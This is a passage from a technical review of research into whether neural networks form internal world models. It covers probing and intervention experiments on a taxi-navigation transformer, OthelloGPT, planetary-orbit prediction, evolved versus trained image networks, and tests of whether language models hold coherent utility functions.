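In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT. It has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections to get a direction representing that intersection. They then identified a taxi's position on new rides by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

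To test whether the network used these directions, the researchers chose two intersections that were each one move from the same goal but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the residual stream and added the second's. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would reach the goal from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8 per cent of trials when they used the directions of random intersections.

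The network also represents the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues passed each intersection's direction through the network's final output step, they recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections. To test whether the network represents where those moves lead, they inserted an intersection's direction, supplied a move, and looked at which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6 per cent of streets and was in the top five for 93.3 per cent. In a separate test on ordinary rides, linear probes identified the next intersection for 89.2 per cent of legal moves at intersections the researchers had not used to fit the probes.

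TaxiGPT updates its stored position at each step instead of retracing the whole ride. On rides of about 30 moves, the current position could be read with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Erasing the stored positions from earlier in the ride cut this to 14.8 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 91.7 per cent when the last six positions were left in place. Erasing the stored record of the moves made almost no difference.

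The network chooses among legal moves using what the researchers call a *goal compass*, a circular pattern of activity that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a direction they chose, the taxi headed that way, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, success on trips of 18 to 32 moves fell from 94 to 23 per cent, although more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal.

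### How a good map produces illegal moves

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to superposition. Most of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions fits into 244 dimensions, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is only 48 degrees. Activity that represents one intersection therefore partly activates others. Let $w$ be the strength of the activity along the true intersection's direction, $\theta$ the angle between that direction and a wrong intersection's, and $n$ the additional noise along the wrong one. The wrong intersection becomes the more active of the two when

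$$w\cos\theta + n > w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > w(1-\cos\theta)$$

The researchers measured a typical signal strength $w$ of 360 in slips from which the network recovered and 171 in one of the worst kinds of failure. At 360, a neighbour 48 degrees away needs noise of about 119 to win, and an almost unrelated intersection, with a cosine of 0.08, needs about 331. At 171, those figures fall to about 56 and 157. As the signal weakens, less noise is needed for a wrong intersection to win, even one that has little in common with the true one. The network then favours moves that are legal at the wrong intersection, some of which are illegal where the taxi is.

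The signal weakens most on long trips. The median distance from origin to destination was 32 moves in the map-drawing test and 9 in training. Positions where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 0.1 per cent of positions in training and 5.4 per cent in the test. More than half of the rides that left the street network left it at one of these positions. The network seems to have learned part of the weakening. When the researchers changed only the destination, from a nearby one to a distant one, the signal for the taxi's current position weakened in 87 per cent of cases. They don't know what purpose this serves.

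The network tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions, which limits the damage when it confuses them. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement *affordance packing*. If noise makes the network confuse two intersections that both allow only north and east, its next move will still be legal, and it can then use the stored recent positions to correct the mistake. In most of the slips from which the network recovered, the two intersections had identical legal moves.

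Several repairs support this explanation. In one group of failures, a wrong intersection with a fairly similar direction had become the most active. Removing its extra activity cut the probability of an illegal move by 55 per cent, strengthening the true signal cut it by 56 per cent, and clearing all the noise among intersection directions cut it by 80 per cent. Random edits of the same size had much less effect. In another group, the true intersection was still the most active but several wrong ones were active too, and clearing the noise cut the probability of an illegal move by 90 per cent.

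The researchers then reinforced the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success on detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. This is good evidence that poor tracking of position causes many of the failures. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, perhaps because the edit was too crude to remove the noise or because the network has other weaknesses on unfamiliar routes.

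This explanation may also account for the strange map. In the control, Vafa and colleagues relabelled isolated moves in rides that otherwise followed real streets. When TaxiGPT loses track of its position, it makes moves that would be valid at some other corner, and its later moves may continue from the wrong place. An algorithm that reconstructs streets from these rides would add more false connections than it would from the randomly relabelled ones.

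### What the compression score measures

The network can get a low compression score even when it represents two routes as leading to the same corner. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, and both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. They then took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The score fell from 0.983 with goals one to four moves away to 0.167 with goals more than 60 moves away, although both routes still decoded to the correct intersection in 99.8 per cent of cases across all distances. The routes were the same throughout, so the drop must come from what happened after the taxis reached the shared corner.

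The test is also very strict about long continuations. With the most distant goals, a typical continuation had 85 moves, so 30 of them contain about 2,550 moves, and the pair fails if a single move falls below the threshold. If each move independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of passing, only about 8 per cent of pairs (0.999²⁵⁵⁰) would pass. With the nearest goals, where a typical continuation had 17 moves, about 60 per cent would. A high score can also be misleading, because a network can predict the same wrong continuation after both routes. Early in its training, a smaller network scored 0.404 even though fewer than 2 per cent of its rides stayed on real streets.

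Long continuations cannot explain every low score. Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of the test to language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats, where each continuation was a single statement. They presented two lists of clues that left the same arrangements possible, then asked whether the statement was consistent with each list. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. Ordinary mistakes could still produce a low score, because a model failed if its answers for the two lists differed on any one of five statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would score only 0.37.

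### Having a map and using it

The two groups disagree partly because they set different standards. Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered the map only if it allows the same legal continuations after every route to the same place. TaxiGPT fails that standard, whatever it represents internally. Beckmann and colleagues ask what the network represents and whether those representations guide its moves. The behavioural standard is better for judging whether to trust the network on a long trip, while the internal evidence is more useful for explaining or repairing a failure.

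The internal evidence also helps show what kind of fragmentation this is. TaxiGPT's routes make its model look inconsistent, because they imply streets that no single map could contain. Its internal activity, however, suggests that it has one good map but an unreliable way of locating the taxi on it. The network as a whole is closer to having a partial model, which works in familiar situations and fails in rare ones. Mathematical proofs that a world model can be recovered from behaviour alone assume an agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals, and TaxiGPT isn't reliable enough on long trips to meet that assumption.

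Still, the evidence that TaxiGPT uses its map is narrower than the evidence that it has one. The teleportation test covers a single move next to the goal. Beckmann and colleagues also recovered latitude and longitude from the intersection directions, with an R² of 0.988, but did not show that the network uses them. The evidence about where streets lead is mixed. In a smaller network, the correct next intersection was in the top five of the insertion test for 59 per cent of streets partway through training and 32 per cent at the end. Over the same period, the accuracy of the linear probes rose from 72 to 83 per cent. The researchers prefer the probes because they suspect that the insertion test becomes too artificial as the network changes how it uses past positions. They may be right, but the evidence that the network uses its knowledge of positions is still stronger than the evidence that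 it uses its knowledge of where each street leads.

Other researchers have found the same gap in language models between having information and using it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that a linear probe could read the correct number of repeated words from the layer of Llama-3.2 where its wrong answer formed. In *Represented but Not Used*, Aghzal (2026) found in two environments that language-model agents can encode how good each available action is and still choose a worse one.

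### Shortest routes and random walks

TaxiGPT was the most successful of the three networks that Vafa and colleagues built. When Beckmann and colleagues applied their methods to the other two, they found much poorer maps:

| Training rides | Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | Next intersection found by probe | Rides with no illegal move | Success on detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
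| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| Shortest routes with delays | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.054 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |

The original conclusion largely holds for these two networks. Both had a working goal compass, so they represented roughly which way to go, but they did not represent most intersections precisely. The network trained on routes with delays was as large as TaxiGPT and processed more training data in total, counting repeats, so a lack of training doesn't explain its poor map. Training on random walks may produce a better map because the walks include places and turns that an efficient driver would avoid.

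In the shortest-route network, a linear probe read the taxi's position correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the averaging method. But teleporting the taxi with the probe's directions succeeded in 20.5 per cent of trials, compared with 35.5 per cent for the averaging method. The network contains more information about position than the table suggests, but the researchers could not show that this information controls its moves to the same extent.

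Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in much smaller worlds. They trained transformers on a million four-by-four grids, each with new names for its squares. One network predicted the next step of random walks. By its eighth layer, erasing all its information about past directions did not affect its ability to complete loops of four to twelve steps, so by then it had computed its position on some kind of map. A second network, trained to give shortest paths, depended on the past directions in every layer. It was perfect on its training task but solved only 3.6 per cent of straight trips across a five-by-five grid. Further training with random walks as input made it more flexible but did not remove that dependence. The two networks differed in their tasks as well as their training data.

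After two or three steps, the random-walk network in this study tended to predict that the walker would turn back, which is always legal. Its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 71 per cent at around 11 steps, then rose above 96 per cent after 30 steps. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the network switches from this simple rule to its map once it has seen enough of the grid. If so, even a network with a good map can be mildly compartmentalised, with the length of the walk determining which method it uses.

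### Training a network to predict its own next state

A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so ordinary training does not force it to summarise a ride as a single position. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a reason to do so. Alongside the transformer, they train a small network $f$ to predict the transformer's next internal state $h_{t+1}$ from its current state $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$:

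$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

Training penalises errors in predicting the next token, the gap between the predicted state and the real one, and differences between the token predictions that the two states would produce. The small network shapes the transformer only during training and is not used afterwards.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if next-token and next-state predictions are both perfect, $h_t$ is a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. The current state gives the probabilities of the next token. The state and that token together give the next state, which gives the probabilities of the token after it, and so on to the end of the sequence. The theorem does not guarantee a compact map, however. A state that stored the entire ride would also meet both conditions, but two routes to the same corner would then have different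 states. Any pressure to merge them has to come from the limited size of the state and the simplicity of $f$.

The new method did make the states more compact. On the random-walk rides, the activity of a transformer trained this way occupied 53 effective dimensions, compared with about 160 for an ordinary one. The compression score rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of rides that remained valid after random detours rose from 85 to 95 per cent. Training a transformer to predict several tokens ahead worked just as well on detours, but its compression score was 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens improved both compression and performance on detours for the shortest-route rides, where the original networks had poor maps.

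These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one and tested only trips that could be completed in 50 moves, where Vafa and colleagues had allowed up to 100. The shorter limit removes many of the distant goals on which TaxiGPT loses track of its position. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original tests on the same two transformers, the advantage of next-state prediction shrank. Compression was 0.556 with it and 0.523 without it, and success on the harder detours, which always replace the network's move with the lowest-ranked legal one, was 78.5 per cent with it and 77.5 without it. The clearest gains were in the network's internal states, where probes found the correct next intersection 94.8 per cent of the time instead of 81.9. On long trips, the network tracked its position incorrectly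 on 0.24 per cent of moves instead of 0.56.

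## Othello, planetary orbits and images: one rule or many

No short rule generates Manhattan's street map, so a network has to learn it street by street, as TaxiGPT did. Board games and planetary orbits, by contrast, follow a few rules. A network could predict them well by learning those rules, or by learning many rules of thumb that each work only in some situations. The two kinds of network might make the same predictions on familiar examples but very different ones on new examples.

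### The board inside OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so working out the board from a list of moves requires replaying them.

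Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw only the names of the squares, as 60 unrelated tokens, and had to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation does not explain this accuracy, because when the researchers removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on games the network could not have seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

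The researchers then trained probes to identify, from the network's activity, whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with two layers were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent. When the researchers altered the activity so that a probe gave a different colour for one square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

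Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its output every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6 per cent of squares. The researchers could also flip a disc by adding one of the probes' directions to the residual stream. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions then contained an average of 0.10 errors, down from 2.72 without the edit.

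### A rule for part of one row

These experiments show that OthelloGPT represents the board internally and uses that representation, but not how it computes it. A programmer would write one rule that checks all eight directions from the new disc and flips any line of enemy discs that ends in a friendly one. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, instead found what looked like many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

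In one example, B4 and C4 are black, D4 is white, and White plays A4. This traps the two black discs and turns them white, so all four squares are now white. It is Black's turn, so the correct label for all four is "theirs". An early neuron uses a cruder test. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are both occupied, which gives the right result here.

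The test ignores the colours of the discs. Suppose instead that B4, C4 and D4 are all black, E4 is empty, and White plays A4 to capture a disc on a diagonal. No disc in the row changes colour, but the neuron fires anyway and pushes all three squares toward the wrong colour. Lin and colleagues found that in cases like this the network took more layers to reach the right colours, as other rules outweighed the mistaken one.

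The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues searched three of the later layers for neurons that responded to a few patterns favouring the same move. These neurons detected 75 per cent of all the patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons mostly tracked how many moves the players had made, which is useful because corners and edges rarely become playable until late in the game.

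Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average, so no single neuron mattered much. The researchers' best guess was that the network's whole algorithm is a bag of heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

### Finding the rules automatically

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

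They also tested whether the neurons did what the trees predicted. For each square, they picked two patterns that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons that the trees linked to the first. Outside the central squares, the move lost more than 90 per cent of its probability in 34 per cent of positions where the first pattern made it legal, but in only 8 per cent of positions where the second did.

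The neurons therefore have fairly specific effects, but in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so something else must also support it. More than half of the neurons in the layer did not fit a short rule. Some may follow rules that take more than four questions to express. Others may be part of more general mechanisms, and Singh and colleagues cite evidence of circuits that carry changes of colour from one move to the next across the whole board.

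The network may also change its method during a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be playable, so a simpler test may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions correctly in endgames, so the network seems to use the simpler method alongside that representation rather than in place of it.

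### One board from many rules

Many disconnected rules can produce a single board because later layers read only the sum of what earlier neurons added to the residual stream. Suppose the mistaken row rule adds 2 to the score for "B4 is theirs", and two other rules subtract 1.5 each. The total is −1, so later layers treat B4 as "mine". In Egan's terms, the board is "always on", because every later neuron has access to the same squares.

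A theorem that requires only a single credence function applies however an agent arrives at its credences, but how it arrives at them matters a great deal for predicting where it will go wrong. A collection of local rules can have a gap at one corner of the board and work perfectly everywhere else, whereas an agent that has misunderstood the general rule will make the same mistake all over the board.

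A bag of rules and an algorithm also may not be different things. One commenter on Lin and colleagues' post points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a machine did all those checks at once, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated tests. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list. A single template would cover two rows if the rule for one were the rule for the row above moved down a square, but no short description would work if every square had its own shortcuts and exceptions.

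The neuron that ignores colour looks like a shortcut of this second kind, but another commenter gives a reason for it. A game can last 60 moves, and OthelloGPT has only eight layers, so it cannot replay the game one move at a time. Its early layers also cannot use the finished board that its later layers computed at the previous move. When the row neuron fires, the colours of B4 and C4 are still partly unknown, because they depend on earlier captures. A rough guess followed by corrections may be close to the best this architecture can do. The Sokoban agents had an easier task, because their architecture let them learn each rule once and use it at every square.

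### Other networks and broken rules

More than one network learns to represent the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A linear map could also convert one model's internal activity into something very similar to another's. This suggests that the models represent much the same thing, but they could still compute it by different rules.

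The models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row, with error rates of 2.8 to 6.2 per cent. If the second move had been as reliable as the first, the rate would have stayed below 0.2 per cent. When the training data was about 140,000 championship games, a much smaller set in which experts play only a narrow range of positions, the two-move error rate rose to between 22 and 37 per cent. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an earlier finding that an OthelloGPT trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. As with the taxi routes, the network learned more about its world from random behaviour than from skilled behaviour.

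Cao and colleagues studied three ways to break the rules: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. The version of OthelloGPT trained on random games gave all illegal moves combined a probability of no more than about 7 per cent, with the highest figure at the end of the game. (The much lower error rate that Li and colleagues reported counts only the network's top prediction.)

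Linear probes applied to the network's activity after a move could identify whether the move was legal and, if not, which kind of rule it broke. A cruder detector, which used no labelled examples and measured only how far the activity shifted from one move to the next, ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68 per cent of the time. These results show that the network reacts to broken rules, but not that it contains three general rules, because many local tests combined could produce the same signals.

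Some game-playing networks do more than match local patterns. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves internally, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions.

### The inductive bias probe

Researchers can also look for a general rule by teaching a trained network something new and seeing how it generalises. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this test an *inductive bias probe* in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Suppose researchers randomly label every board "yes" or "no" and briefly train the network further on 100 labelled examples. If the network generalises from the board, it should give the same answer for any two sequences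 that reach the same board, even if that board was not among the examples.

The researchers repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two scores. If $\phi(x)$ is the board that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is the network's answer after training on dataset $D$, the scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

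R-IB measures whether the network treats identical boards alike, and D-IB measures whether it tells different boards apart. A network that always output "yes" would score perfectly on R-IB and fail D-IB. The researchers rescale both so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. It was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same legal moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). Networks trained to output the whole board often produced one that had some squares wrong but still implied the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to predict the next move. This is compatible with the accurate probes in OthelloGPT, because a probe that classifies 99.6 per cent of squares correctly would get all 64 right only 77 per cent of the time if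 its errors were independent.

The scores are hard to interpret, though. A transformer with no Othello training did as well as the trained one on the first measure (0.71) and better on the second (0.84). Yet the trained network was much better at learning new tasks that depend on the board. For example, it judged which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for the untrained one, so it had clearly learned something useful about the board that these scores did not capture. Vafa and colleagues do report correlations of between 0.46 and 0.97 between the scores and performance on such tasks.

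### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. It did this almost perfectly on new systems, with an R² above 0.9999. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

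$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

First, they applied the inductive bias probe, using 100 small datasets whose answers depended on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The network often generalised in similar ways to very different systems and inconsistently across similar ones. They then fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly.

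Finally, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples and got five formulas, none of which made sense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. As a check, they gave the true masses and positions to a simple method that copies the answers from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on that method's predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

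A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network cannot work out the force from the orbit alone. For this reason, the training data included two known forces from each test system, which makes it hard to blame the failure on missing information.

The claim that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample goes further than the evidence, because all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. Symbolic regression returns a formula however poor the predictions are. It could easily produce five different formulas from a single inaccurate function if it is run on different points each time. The experiment shows that the network did not learn Newton's law from the examples, but it does not show that the network contains several laws.

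### Kepler's model and Newton's

The failure also doesn't show that the network's original predictions lacked a coherent model. Decades before Newton, Kepler predicted the positions of the planets by treating each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This single model covers every planet and does not involve force. A network that had learned it would predict orbits very well and could still fail the force test.

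Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that transformers can learn either model, depending on how much of the past they can see. They used a simpler world, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun. If the time between observations, $\Delta t$, is short, Newton's approach needs only the last two positions:

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - GM\frac{\vec{r}_t}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

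Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position can be calculated by continuing its motion in a straight line and bending that path towards the sun to account for gravity. When Liu and colleagues gave a network only two positions from which to predict the next, a linear probe could read the force from the network's activity with an R² of 0.999, but the shape of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The network given 100 positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Ordinary training therefore did not favour the Newtonian calculation.

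These were new networks in an easier setting, so they don't show what Vafa and colleagues' network had learned. But Liu and colleagues found a possible reason for that network's trouble with forces. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, and a linear probe could recover positions from those tokens' vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions inaccurately will have trouble learning any law that depends on distance.

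A network that has learned only elliptical orbits has a partial model. It correctly predicts undisturbed orbits but can't predict what a planet would do if something knocked it off course. This limitation is different from having many conflicting laws.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's response to every input it will ever get. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture, which is impossible for a language model.

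The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The site made random changes to the networks behind those pictures, sometimes adding neurons, and showed visitors the results. A skull could emerge without anyone aiming for one. In its ancestry, symmetry came first, then something like a face, and only later the skull. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the finished picture, which produced a skull that looks the same as the first.

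To find out whether a network stores a regularity once or in pieces, they changed one weight at a time. The logic is easiest to see with two eyes at equal distances from the centre line. A network could draw them with either of these formulas, where $x$ is the horizontal position:

$$e^{-(x-c)^2} + e^{-(x+c)^2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad e^{-(x-a)^2} + e^{-(x+b)^2}$$

When $a = b = c$, the two formulas draw identical pictures. The first uses $c$ as the distance for both eyes, so increasing it moves both outwards. The second uses a separate number for each eye, so increasing $a$ moves only one, and the face is symmetrical only because $a$ and $b$ happen to be equal.

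Single weights in the evolved network often controlled something recognisable, such as how far the mouth opened, and most changes kept the face symmetrical. Changing single weights in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense. Pictures of individual neurons showed symmetry in the early layers of the evolved network, but only in the final output of the trained one. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to display, but published the full set. They found the same difference between the networks when they changed many weights at once in random directions, and in two other Picbreeder images.

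The trained network's condition is called a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because information about one thing is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce this condition. Gradient descent may not be the main cause, because in an earlier experiment Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce particular pictures without human guidance, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Picbreeder's visitors also contributed a liking for symmetrical pictures, which neither algorithm had.

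### From small pictures to large models

Learning a single picture is an unusual task, because the training data include every pixel and a network loses nothing by storing the two halves of a face separately. Language models learn from far more text than they can memorise, so reusing a rule saves space. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on enough different skulls might store symmetry once, and leave that experiment for later. Gradient descent also doesn't always entangle what a network learns, since the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained kept independent processes in nearly orthogonal subspaces.

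Kumar and colleagues offer little evidence of their own from large models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 did not have this problem. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. These are a few trials on old models, and the second comparison is not quite fair, because replacing one word in a sentence can make the next ungrammatical. Kumar and colleagues also cite more relevant studies of how language models do arithmetic internally, which found that models use many rules that each apply to a limited range of numbers, and that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates.

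They also suggest that larger models may stop making such mistakes by covering more cases, while staying just as fractured inside. That may be true, but then good behaviour would not be evidence against the hypothesis. Testing it in a large model would require something like the weight experiment, but a language model's behaviour can't be shown in a single picture.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, approached the question by trying to prevent the fracturing. They repeated the comparison with a Picbreeder butterfly, and ordinary training again produced irregular, asymmetrical patterns in the neurons. They then added a second network that compresses each neuron's pattern of activity and tries to reconstruct it. The main network had to keep both its drawing errors and the reconstruction errors low:

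$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the extra term favours them. The new network drew almost the same butterfly, with neurons that looked much more orderly and symmetrical. Gradient descent can therefore find better-organised solutions if something pushes it towards them. But the researchers judged the improvement by eye, and a network whose neurons have tidy patterns may still store the same regularity more than once.

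They also tried the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The standard version, which already had a penalty on large weights, fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps. It then got almost every new problem wrong for tens of thousands of steps, and mastered them at around step 79,000. With the extra term, the typical network needed about a twelfth as many steps. This links regular representations to better generalisation, at least on one small problem. The standard run also shows that ordinary training can eventually replace memorised answers with a solution that works for the whole problem, long after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training examples.

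## Beliefs and preferences of deployed language models

Deployed language models learn from text about nearly everything, so researchers cannot write down the correct world model and look for it inside the network, as they can for a street map or a planetary orbit. Most instead collect a model's answers and check whether a single utility function, or a single credence function, could have produced them all. A large study in 2025 found that a single utility function fitted well, and fitted larger models better. Several experiments in 2026 tested the same idea in other ways and found much less support for it.

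### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot". The model had to answer only "A" or "B" to show which state of the world it would prefer. The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

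They then treated the utility of each outcome $x$ as a random quantity with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for some inconsistency in the answers. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two means by a measure of how much the utilities vary:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The model should then choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(d)$, where $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices.

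Suppose there are three outcomes, a parrot, a bicycle and an umbrella, and every variance is ½, so the formula's denominator is 1. A model picks the parrot over the bicycle 84 per cent of the time, and the bicycle over the umbrella equally often. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, each gap in utility must be about 1, and utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit. If these utilities are right, the model should also pick the parrot over the umbrella about 98 per cent of the time, because Φ(2) is about 0.98, even though that comparison wasn't used in the fitting. If it does, one utility function accounts for all three comparisons. If it instead picks the umbrella over the parrot 84 per cent of the time, its preferences are circular. With equal variances, the best fit then gives all three outcomes the same utility and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, when the actual rate is 84 per cent.

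In the largest models, the probability of such a circle among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1 per cent. A model that chose at random would produce one 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are circular. Larger models also had more decisive preferences, which depended less on how the researchers presented the options. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

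The procedure averages a model's answers over both orders of the two options, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent between the outcomes, not as inconsistent. A ranking of guaranteed outcomes involves no probabilities, so it can't show that a model combines its desires with a credence function.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used gambles to test whether models' choices obeyed the axioms behind expected utility. Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that answered at once. When Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, chose between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched sharply to the gamble at the point where the gamble became worth more on average. However, because the researchers supplied the probabilities, these choices reveal little about the models' own beliefs.

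### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a fitted utility function describes what a model wants, offering the model a preferred outcome should affect its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did, separately for religions, animal species, countries and policies. For the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved in a given group. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, so the models' rankings were very consistent.

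The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which. They chose the one written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and offering a preferred outcome produced no better work than offering none.

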